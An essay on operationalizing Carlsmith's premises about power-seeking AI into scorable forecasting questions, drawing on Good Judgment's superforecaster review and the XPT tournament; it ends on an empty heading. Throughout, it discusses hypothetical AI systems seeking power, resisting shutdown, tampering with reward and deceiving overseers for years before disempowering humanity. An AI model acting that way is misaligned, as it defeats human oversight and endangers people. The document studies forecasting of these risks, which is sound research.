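# Turning AI Risk Premises into Forecasting Questions That Can Be Resolved

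## How a risk premise becomes a question that can be scored

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They usually build the argument from premises, which must all be true for the argument to work. People who reject the conclusion tend to give the premises lower probabilities than people who accept it. We could find out whose judgement is better by treating each premise as a forecast and waiting to see whether it comes true. This requires operationalization, which means replacing a vague term with an observable condition so that someone can check the forecast later.

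Three organisations have done much of this work. Good Judgment is a company that grew out of a research team in a forecasting competition held by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Good Judgment says the team did so well that IARPA ended the competition after two years and kept only that team on. The company selects its superforecasters, who are generalists, for their accuracy on earlier, mostly short-range questions. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting methods, and in 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

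### Six premises and their loose terms

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the argument six premises and a date, 2070. In plain words:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build "APS systems". These have advanced capability (they beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as research, strategy or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world) and strategic awareness (the model is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would bring about).
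2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that do and still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways (say, collectively causing over $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars), because of problems with their objectives.
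5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it. A forecaster who gives a probability for premise 4, as Good Judgment later asked its superforecasters to do, is estimating how likely it is if premises 1 to 3 are true. If premise 2 turns out to be false, the forecast on premise 4 can't be scored.

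Premise 1 is hard to score because "possible and financially feasible" describes what somebody could build, so the right answer may be yes even if no company has built an APS system by 2070. The definition of an APS system is also loose. Carlsmith concedes that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise, and that the tasks which confer power will change as technology and society do. For agentic planning, he requires only something close enough to human planning to justify similar predictions. By that standard he counts the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero as planners and rules out thermostats, but he leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft, qualifies. Since Carlsmith could not classify a system that already existed, a judge using the same definition in 2070 is unlikely to do better.

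Premise 2 doesn't specify an event to look for or a threshold for "strong". Carlsmith also uses "incentives" broadly. He says that if people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay as much for fire-resistant ones. So proof that no customer wanted an agentic system would not refute the premise. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering projects, one of which may never be finished, and there is no unit for "much harder".

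Premise 5 is hard to score because of the word "permanently". A judge in 2070 would have to predict the rest of history to confirm the premise. Premise 6 is a judgement of value. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation could realistically develop. In a footnote he considers how to make this definition more precise, but leaves the matter unresolved. If a good future counts as "open" merely because some future regime could choose it, then even a lasting tyranny leaves very good futures open. If one instead measures the expected value of the future, then learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as a catastrophe.

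Carlsmith wrote that his premises lacked the precision that prediction markets need. He invited others to operationalize them but warned that "overly-precise versions can also artificially slim down the relevant scenarios". He also noted that two people arguing over a premise may have different things in mind.

Even a sympathetic paraphrase can change what a premise claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's and notes that they are closely related but not identical. It uses situational awareness where Carlsmith uses strategic awareness. Situational awareness is a system's awareness that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or deployment. A system could know that it was in training and still poorly understand what it could do with more power, so the two versions of the premise could get different answers.

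### What a complete question contains

That leaves premise 4, the only one with a figure. To turn it into a question that can be settled, a writer needs an observable outcome, the cause that must have produced it, a deadline, a judge, and rules for unclear cases. The judge is the person, panel, organisation or data source that settles the question. Forecasters call the written rules covering all five the resolution criteria. Premise 4 has an outcome of sorts, a cause and a deadline, but no judge and no rules for unclear cases.

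Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question's wording is complete. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future, but could not read the questioner's mind, could answer yes or no without asking what it meant.

Even if the clairvoyant could see every payment, every log file and every number inside every AI system, she couldn't score premise 4 without agreed definitions of its terms. She would need to know whether "damage" includes deaths or a fall in share prices, over how many years losses may add up, and whose intentions count. Carlsmith classes power-seeking as unintended even where a designer thought it highly likely and deployed the system anyway, and he admits that this choice "isn't particularly principled". She would also need a rule for telling misalignment from incompetence. If an AI system trading shares loses money because it misjudged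 a price, Carlsmith calls that a failure of competence; the system would be misaligned only if it had been pursuing something other than profit. He has no rigorous account of this distinction and doubts that the line will always be easy to draw.

A repaired version might read: "By 31 December 2070, will a named panel find that AI systems acting without their operators' authorisation caused at least $1 trillion (2021 dollars) of direct economic loss within any twelve months?" The clairvoyant could answer that, given a list of panel members and a definition of direct loss. But it is now a different question. "Without authorisation" replaces a fact about the system's objectives, so an ordinary software fault might count. Carlsmith also thinks a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for a long time after deployment, until open power-seeking was worth the risk, and during that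 time the answer would be no even though the system was misaligned.

The rules for unclear cases can determine whether a premise gets scored. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well forecasters discover useful information, uses a language model to resolve questions from news articles. The model is instructed to declare a question unresolvable if the data are missing, the criteria are ambiguous, the evidence is indirect, the date of first occurrence is uncertain or the sources conflict. That is sensible for a benchmark, where discarding a question does little harm. But the same rule would probably discard premise 4 even if it had come true, since evidence about why an AI system did something is likely to be indirect.

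### How often ordinary questions fail

Even professionally written questions about next month's events can go wrong. The platform usually responds by annulling the question, which means cancelling it and scoring nobody. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They estimate a rate of about 4% for questions written by their own system of language models. The comparison is weak because the lower figure is based on 3 annulments in a sample of 100, and its 95% interval, from 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus rate.

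In all three cases, the problem was the data source. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one question, and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues had already screened for ambiguity by checking whether ten people looking at a question would agree, which is similar to the clairvoyance test. Only questions with the top rating passed. Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the generated questions still rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

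There is less evidence on disputes. The same paper says that curated questions often face disputes over resolution, but it gives no rate. The disagreement rate among its automated judges is a rough substitute. Three AI agents ruled on 1,499 questions and failed to agree on 131 of them, about 9%. The three agents alone would have annulled none. All five annulments came from a different model that Bosse and colleagues used as a tiebreaker, so whether a question was annulled depended partly on which model judged it.

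These questions covered matters such as court cases and hurricanes, with deadlines no more than about three months away. A question about 2070 leaves decades for its source to disappear or its terms to change meaning. Questions that long will probably have a higher failure rate, though almost none have come due.

### The Brier score

Once a question has an answer, forecasters can get a score. The common choice is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

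(p − y)²

Here p is the probability given, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Say Ana gives an event 90% and Ben gives it 60%. If it happens, Ana's higher confidence gives her the better score, (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 compared with Ben's 0.16. If it does not, she scores much worse than Ben, 0.81 compared with 0.36.

The error is squared so that Ana's best policy is to report what she believes. If she believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

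Published scores can be compared directly only if they use the same scale. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. On this doubled scale, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 as roughly the middle of the field and 0.132 as very close to the best superforecasters. Bosse and colleagues report 0.134 for an AI forecaster built on Gemini 3 Pro, but they use the single scale, so the equivalent doubled score is about 0.27. Their forecaster also answered different questions.

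This arithmetic requires an agreed value of y. Suppose two judges accept that AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage but disagree about whether faulty objectives were to blame. The judge who blames faulty objectives sets y to 1, which gives Ana a much better score than the other forecaster, while the second judge sets y to 0, which gives her a much worse one. Annulling the question would spare both forecasters an unfair score, but it would provide no information about either of them.

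Scores do little to separate forecasters who disagree about small probabilities. Suppose Ana gives a catastrophe a 5% chance and Ben gives it 0.5%. If it does not happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.000025. Ana's estimate was ten times Ben's, but the gap between their scores would be too small to notice beside the normal variation in scores on a few ordinary questions.

### Rigour against relevance

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a new kind of tournament for such risks in March 2022, a few months before the XPT. Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose research gave rise to the idea of superforecasters. The first of the ten challenges the paper lists is a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are often of doubtful relevance to the long-run risk, and critics had already dismissed earlier tournaments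 as games of trivial pursuit. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve, and the answers may then come too late to use.

Karger and colleagues wanted a portfolio that combined questions that a judge can settle strictly but that may not be very relevant with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to settle. To connect the two kinds, they suggested clusters of early-warning indicators. Each indicator should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the other indicators, so that it adds new information. For distant outcomes, they also suggested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

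They also proposed conditional trees, in which forecasts about near events branch into forecasts about later ones. Their example starts with whether AI will score above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems, then asks whether annual world economic growth will exceed 15% by 2045, and ends with whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Anyone with the test results could quickly settle the first question, but the last still contains the undefined term "existential catastrophe", with all the difficulties that Carlsmith's footnote raised. The Forecasting Research Institute then experimented with such trees until October 2023.

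A portfolio helps only if accuracy on the near-term questions is evidence of accuracy on the long-term ones. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how quickly that relationship would weaken. They also had no objective way to judge whether the indicators were well chosen.

### The design of the XPT

Several of these ideas went into the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI's introduction to its posts on the tournament, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though FRI has elsewhere reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The tournament had 59 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other threats, with horizons from a couple of years to the end of the century.

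Participants went through four stages of deliberation, worked in teams and wrote rationales explaining their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded both accuracy and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-term accuracy was linked to forecasts of existential risk.

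Persuasion was hard work in practice. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled that their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, that feedback often took more than a week, and that a single early forecast took some 90 minutes. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex arguments. Commenters also reported that about 19% of superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of experts, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who finished were therefore a selected group, and their forecasts are weak evidence of what specialists in general believe.

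The long horizons also meant that the Forecasting Research Institute could score only part of the tournament within a few years. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasts for 2050 and 2100 cannot be scored yet.

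## Asking superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises as written

Good Judgment put Carlsmith's six premises to a group of superforecasters almost word for word. The premises had no judge and no rules for unclear cases, so nobody will be able to score most of the answers. But the answers do show how skilled forecasters handle the premises before anyone has turned them into resolvable questions.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid for the review under a $231,000 contract. It wanted the superforecasters' own probabilities for his premises. It also wanted forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work) would arrive and how likely AGI was to drive humanity extinct or permanently limit its potential.

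Twenty-one superforecasters worked alone and wrote reviews in September 2022. Good Judgment listed ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters added their own. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for a last round and took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

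### Multiplying the medians

Because the premises are conditional, multiplying down a column gives the probability that all of them so far are true.

| Premise | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 80% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 72% | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 58% | 41.8% | 40% | 20.8% |
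| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 25% | 10.4% | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 5% | 0.52% | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.21% | 95% | 5.1% |

The superforecasters' medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises all hold, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their probability falls below his once premise 4 is included, and premise 5 widens the gap by a factor of eight. With all the premises included, their probability is about one twenty-fifth of his.

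Carlsmith based his high probabilities for the middle premises on competition. If APS systems are useful and safe ones are much harder to build, he expected the less responsible developers to use risky ones anyway and the rest to feel pressure to follow. He gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, mainly because smaller failures might serve as warnings and because everyone involved would have strong reasons to avoid such a damaging mistake. On premise 5, he acknowledged a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power, but thought that a world that had already let the damage happen would be in a dire position.

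Twelve people had reviewed Carlsmith's report before Good Judgment's group did, and they disagreed about the same step. One gave premise 5 a probability of 20%, arguing that people could correct the problem fairly easily unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for years. Another gave it 95%, arguing that useful warnings might never come and that society would probably respond badly if they did.

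The superforecasters also gave a probability that all six premises would hold. The median was 1%, about five times the product of the medians for the individual premises. These two figures can differ without any forecaster making a mistake. Suppose Ana gives two premises 100% and 20%, Ben gives them 20% and 100%, and Cleo gives both of them 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But Ana and Ben each think there is a 20% chance that both premises are true, and Cleo thinks there is a 4% chance, so the median of their overall forecasts is 20%.

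Multiplying the medians can also overstate the forecasters' overall estimate. In the September 2022 round, the product of the medians was 0.9%, while the median overall forecast was 0.3%. Twenty of the forecasters gave a number for all six premises, and multiplying each person's six numbers gives a median product of 0.14%.

Between the two rounds, the product of the medians fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall forecast rose from 0.3% to 1%. The two measures therefore give opposite impressions of whether the group had become more worried. Since new people had joined in the meantime, neither change proves that individuals changed their minds.

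The 1% is the better figure to compare with Carlsmith's, because people actually gave it as their forecast. In his original report, Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low and high guesses for each premise gave results from 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%, so when the superforecasters finished, his estimate was at least ten times theirs.

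### The multi-stage fallacy

Splitting a risk into premises may itself lower the probability estimate, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may judge premise 5 as if from today's world because they fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true and AI systems have already done enormous damage. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give six premises a joint probability of more than 53%, however strong the evidence.

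Good Judgment's survey was close to the one the earlier reviewers had filled in, but added a question on this problem. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether the product of their six answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises held, and if so, in which direction.

Their numbers from September 2022 offer a partial check. Seventeen forecasters gave a single figure for every premise and for the overall risk. Thirteen of them gave an overall figure equal or very close to the product of their answers on the premises, probably because they had just multiplied. If so, their overall figures aren't an independent check on the method. Of the other four, three gave an overall figure higher than their product and one gave a lower figure.

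Two of those three gave overall forecasts much higher than the product of their answers. One forecaster's answers multiply to 0.007%, but the overall forecast was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, with an overall forecast of 15%. The fallacy could have made the products too low, and the direct judgements could have corrected for it. But in both cases the overall figure is identical to the forecaster's answer on premise 5, so they may instead have treated premise 5 as a question about the world in general and ignored the conditions attached to it.

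Some earlier reviewers thought the argument was structured the wrong way round. One, who put the overall risk above 77%, objected that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Another, who put it at 30%, compared the problem to a board game in which a good player looks for positions from which winning is nearly certain. Here that would mean a stable state in which no developer anywhere deploys a system that disempowers humanity. The premises lead a reader to think about whether some particular system will take over, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be. Carlsmith agreed that a stable state of this kind matters and that his report could have stressed it more. But he thought forecasting good outcomes in general would bring in too much else, such as the misuse of well-behaved AI and risks unrelated to AI.

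Carlsmith had also tried a shorter version of the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%. He didn't think this did much to rule out the bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also warned that shortening an argument can hide how many claims must be true for its conclusion to hold.

The product can also be too low because the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For instance, a system too limited to count as an APS system might seek power, or someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated his 5% as a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two.

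### Where the wording stayed open

The forecasts varied very widely around the medians. The table below shows the full range of the September 2022 forecasts and the range covered by the middle half of the group. It leaves out answers that were not a single number.

| Premise | Lowest | Middle half | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 5% | 28–90% | 91.5% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 20% | 65–95% | 100% |
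| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 5% | 39–70% | 100% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 0.001% | 4–50% | 100% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 0% | 1–30% | 70% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 20–98% | 100% |

Some of this is surely real disagreement about the future. The earlier reviewers, who included AI researchers and philosophers, gave estimates of the overall risk that varied even more, from 0.00002% to over 77%. But some of the superforecasters also interpreted the questions differently.

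The clearest case is a forecaster who answered everything twice, once for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith's report allows for both readings, because it says that strategic awareness "comes in degrees" and gives only a loose test for it. Under that test, the system should be able to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people turning it off. At least two of the twelve earlier reviewers had asked Carlsmith to clarify the term.

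The double answers were distorting the median, so Carlsmith averaged each pair. But the averages are not a forecast under either definition, and they are inconsistent with each other. This forecaster's averaged answers to the premises multiply to about 0.005%, while the averaged overall forecast is 0.1%.

Another forecaster's entries needed more interpretation. Good Judgment's original data had 0.01% for several of them. Carlsmith thought the text of the forecaster's review supported different answers, so he replaced the numbers with "No answer" for premise 3, "Less than .5%" for premise 5 and "<.5% or 5%" for premise 6. A third forecaster's overall probability appears as "20% or around 0%". Answers like these can't be scored with a rule such as the Brier score.

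The forecasts on AGI raise the same problem for the group as a whole. The superforecasters gave 80% to APS systems being feasible by 2070 but only 40% to AGI existing by then. Anyone who held both views would have to give at least 40% to a future in which APS systems were feasible but AGI did not exist. Carlsmith considered the two numbers compatible because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure the differences justified such a large gap.

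There are two obvious differences. "Feasible" is a weaker condition than "exists", and an APS system might beat the best humans at hacking and persuasion but not much else. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for APS systems, and noted that some systems that met it might not be especially threatening. If the superforecasters had such systems in mind when they answered premise 1, that would also help explain their low probabilities for premises 4 and 5.

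The other AGI forecasts were 12% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had published 20% and 60% for the same dates. The definition of AGI matters here too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by 2026 superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a different and demanding definition.

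Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters estimated a 6% chance that loss of control would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. The Future Fund gave a nearly identical statement a 15% chance, and offered $500,000 for published analysis that would move that estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. The superforecasters' figure is just below the lower threshold, although only their question had a 2200 deadline.

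Multiplying the 6% by the 40% for AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, though multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate. That is more than double the 1% the group gave to all six premises being true. Both figures can be right, because the AGI question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen and doesn't require the steps Carlsmith laid out.

Premise 6 has a different kind of problem. Carlsmith describes it as largely a matter of ethics, so no later observation would settle it. Someone who expects powerful AI systems to converge on good objectives, or to lead happy conscious lives, could reasonably answer that disempowerment would not be a catastrophe.

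The group's median for premise 6 obscures a split between experts and non-experts. In September 2022 the forecasters listed as AI experts had a median of 20%, while the non-experts had a median of 96.5%, close to Carlsmith's 95%. The experts may have viewed rule by AI more favourably, and some may have missed the condition that disempowerment had already happened. One of them gave 0.1% both to permanent disempowerment and to its being a catastrophe, which looks more like a judgment of how likely the whole scenario was than of how bad disempowerment would be. Carlsmith's summary of the earlier reviews flags a similar answer as a possible misreading. By May 2023 the whole group's median had fallen from 76.5% to 40%, but the figures don't show whether the forecasters had changed their ethics or their reading of the question.

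### The trillion-dollar clause

Premise 4 looks more promising because of its $1 trillion figure. For scale, Carlsmith compared this with Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $770 billion, and Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

However, the sum is only an example, since the premise refers to "high-impact" power-seeking and introduces the figure with the word "say". If AI systems gained a decisive hold over a government without destroying anything, one judge could count that as high-impact, while another could decide it wasn't because it had cost nothing.

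Even if the sum were a firm threshold, the judge would have to find that misaligned power-seeking had caused the damage. In Carlsmith's example, an AI system is meant to supply electricity to two towns, but faulty objectives lead it to cut one of them off during storms. Carlsmith calls this misaligned but not power-seeking, so the losses wouldn't count, however large they became. If the same system broke into other computers to get more processing power for its plan, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid, the losses would count, even if they and the blackout were the same as before.

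The clause therefore makes "no" easier to resolve than "yes". If AI systems have done far less than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, a judge who takes the sum literally can answer "no" without examining anyone's objectives. If they have done that much damage, its cause will be open to dispute. If the platform annuls the disputed cases, most of the outcomes left to score would be "no", which favours low forecasts.

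Carlsmith mentions the option of setting alignment aside and looking only at unintended or catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. A question about total damage from AI would be much easier to settle. But it would also count accidents that involve no power-seeking, which he considers less dangerous because a system that isn't trying to keep its power won't resist attempts to fix it.

The number didn't bring the forecasters together, either. Premise 4 has the widest full range of the six, from 0.001% to 100%.

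### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little after seeing the results, and he gave three main reasons for not lowering it further. He was mostly unpersuaded by the arguments in the reviews. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers given without arguments, particularly on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. He was even less inclined to defer on premise 6, because he saw it as a question of ethics.

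Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and Carlsmith concerns what AI systems would do and whether people could stop them. Replacing the superforecasters' median for the last premise, which is about ethics, with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%, still a tenth of Carlsmith's.

People who trust forecasting records more can reply that failing to find a new argument in the reviews is weak evidence against the numbers, because two forecasters may know the same arguments and weigh them differently. Carlsmith accepts this. He thinks much of the disagreement is about weights, which are hard to argue over and may be where successful forecasters have their greatest advantage. The written record was also incomplete, since four of the 21 forecasters declined to publish their reviews, including two of the five who had put the overall risk at 5% or more.

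One reader of Carlsmith's response thought the forecasts deserved more attention, as a mostly outside check on what the large effective-altruist organisations believe about their top priority. Carlsmith said he had become more sceptical of his reasoning, partly because of these results and partly because financial markets and academic economists didn't seem to expect explosive growth from AI. He thought consistency required him to change his estimate at least a little, since he would have become more confident if the superforecasters' numbers had been higher than his. But he thought he would have predicted lower numbers from them, so the results justified only a small change.

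The weight of the superforecasters' agreement also depends on how much work they had put into the question. Carlsmith counted the XPT as further evidence that superforecasters arrive at lower numbers than his even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A participant in that tournament told him that most of its superforecasters had not engaged in that way, and that in their own subgroup "barely any arguing happened". Good Judgment's reviewers had at least written about Carlsmith's report specifically, but they had no relevant track record on the premises that made their overall estimate lower than his. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith on whether the technology becomes feasible and whether people want it, which are fairly ordinary subjects for a forecaster. But nobody has a record of forecasting whether humanity can recover from a trillion dollars of damage by machines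 that are trying to keep their power.

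## Replacing existential catastrophe with a count of deaths

Good Judgment's superforecasters had to estimate whether humanity would permanently lose power and whether that would be a catastrophe. No judge will be able to settle either question by 2070. The XPT's organisers avoided both questions by asking how many people AI would kill. Their tournament was already under way when the superforecasters wrote their reviews.

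### Two thresholds

Participants forecast two outcomes, catastrophe and extinction, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. With about 8 billion people alive, that threshold is roughly 800 million deaths. For extinction, AI would have to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", which would leave fewer than one person in 1.6 million alive.

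Counting deaths suits the clairvoyance test because someone who knew every fact about the future would know how many people were alive. In practice, a judge could check the first threshold against population statistics. The second threshold, fewer than 5,000 survivors, would be hard to resolve because so few people would be unlikely to organize the judging of forecasts, but forecasters would still know which number they were forecasting.

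Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The table adds two measures of the gap between the groups.

| Outcome | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 10% of humans die** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
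| Gap in percentage points | 0.34 | 4.27 | 9.87 |
| **Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 left** | | | |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |

For 2100, moving from the catastrophe threshold to the stricter extinction threshold raises the ratio between the two groups' forecasts from 5.6 to 7.9 but shrinks the gap from about 10 percentage points to 2.6. The groups therefore disagree more about extinction when measured by ratio, and more about catastrophe when measured in percentage points. In announcing the results, the Forecasting Research Institute described the groups as furthest apart on AI in percentage-point terms. Percentage points are the better measure for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths, because expected deaths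 rise in proportion to the probability. The ratio is more useful for comparing how the groups reason, since a gap in points has to shrink when both probabilities are close to zero.

Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough idea of where they part ways. Almost any path to extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, since the population would have to fall by about 60% every five years to get from 8 billion to 5,000 in time. The superforecasters' extinction median for 2100 is 18% of their catastrophe median, and the experts' is 25%. If we treat these as the chance that an AI catastrophe goes all the way to extinction, the groups differ by a factor of only 1.4 on that step. They differ by a factor of 5.6 on whether the catastrophe happens at all. (Dividing medians has the same weakness as multiplying them, so this is only approximate.)

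The second step matters much more for 2050. The experts' share hardly changes, at 22%, but the superforecasters' share drops to 4%. The superforecasters apparently thought that even if AI caused a catastrophe by 2050, it was very unlikely to kill nearly everyone by then.

The choice of threshold also changes whether nuclear weapons or AI looks like the greater risk. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. But they gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing human extinction by then, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

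A stricter threshold makes it harder to distinguish the experts' accuracy from the superforecasters' afterwards. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2100, a forecaster who gave the experts' 12% will have a Brier score of 0.0144, compared with 0.0005 for one who gave the superforecasters' 2.13%. For extinction, the scores would be 0.0009 and 0.00001, a gap about one sixteenth as large.

Readers should be most cautious about the smallest figures. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed to a survey of the general public in the tournament's report, in which the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another. Respondents gave percentages in one version and odds in the other, and the example probabilities they saw also differed. Experienced forecasters are probably less suggestible than the public, but the 200-fold ratio for extinction by 2030 compares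 two tiny medians, so readers shouldn't conclude much from it.

### Remote islands and uncontacted tribes

Each XPT team summarized its members' arguments. Much of the discussion of extinction was about the practical difficulty of killing almost everyone, which one team called perhaps the most common argument for a low forecast. That team reasoned that even if misaligned superintelligent systems were already killing people, tracking down enough people to meet the criteria for extinction would take enormous resources, so an AI system would probably have to make human extinction an explicit aim.

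The same team doubted that even an AI system trying to turn everything into paperclips would search every small island and jungle village. Other teams listed likely survivors. One noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples, who need nothing from the rest of civilisation, number about ten thousand. Another compared people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which pose little or no threat to an AI system and so give it no reason to exterminate them.

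These are sensible answers to the question on the form, but they have little to do with whether humans lose control. In the raccoon comparison, humans have already lost it. Raccoons survive in large numbers but have no say in how people run the world, and people in the same position would be disempowered in Carlsmith's sense. The argument is a reason to lower the forecast for extinction, but not the probability of his fifth premise.

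One team gave a reason for a lower forecast on the catastrophe question. It suggested that if AI systems did involve themselves in human affairs, they would probably want "to control and not destroy", because they might see humans as a resource. Under Carlsmith's premises, however, permanent control of humanity by AI systems would itself be an existential catastrophe.

The 5,000 threshold also differs slightly from some teams' idea of extinction. One team argued that humanity would survive the worst possible bioweapon if a single uncontacted tribe isolated itself completely. But if that tribe had a few hundred members and everyone else died, the question would still resolve yes. In the tournament's published data, seven of the 163 forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 are exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Those forecasters may have rounded down, but the possibility of a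 few remote survivors wouldn't justify a forecast of exactly zero.

The argument about logistics assumes that an AI system would have to hunt people down, but some forecasters described cases where it wouldn't. An AI system might lower the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Rival AI systems might fight one another and wipe out humans as a by-product. Living on a remote island would not protect people from any of these. These forecasters also expected AI to develop technologies that nobody has thought of yet, which makes it hard to say what would require too many resources.

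A RAND researcher reasoned similarly in Scientific American in 2025. His team concluded that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave some survivors, who might rebuild the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, which is 160 times the XPT's threshold. The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat because a combination of pathogens could probably kill almost everyone, but the AI system would then have to deal with the survivors. As in the XPT, asking about extinction led the researchers to focus on the last few survivors.

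Some of the XPT's arguments apply to both questions. One team expected the major military powers to attack an AI system while it was still trying to gain control of mines, robot factories and the supply of computer chips. If that is right, both disempowerment and extinction are less likely. Another team's AI expert argued, on the other side, that a system that had tampered with its own source of reward would expect people to shut it down and could protect itself only by stopping them. This is close to Carlsmith's account of why AI systems might seek power. The teams' summaries don't show how much weight forecasters gave each argument, so readers can't derive a forecast for disempowerment from the forecasts for deaths.

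### Survivors without power

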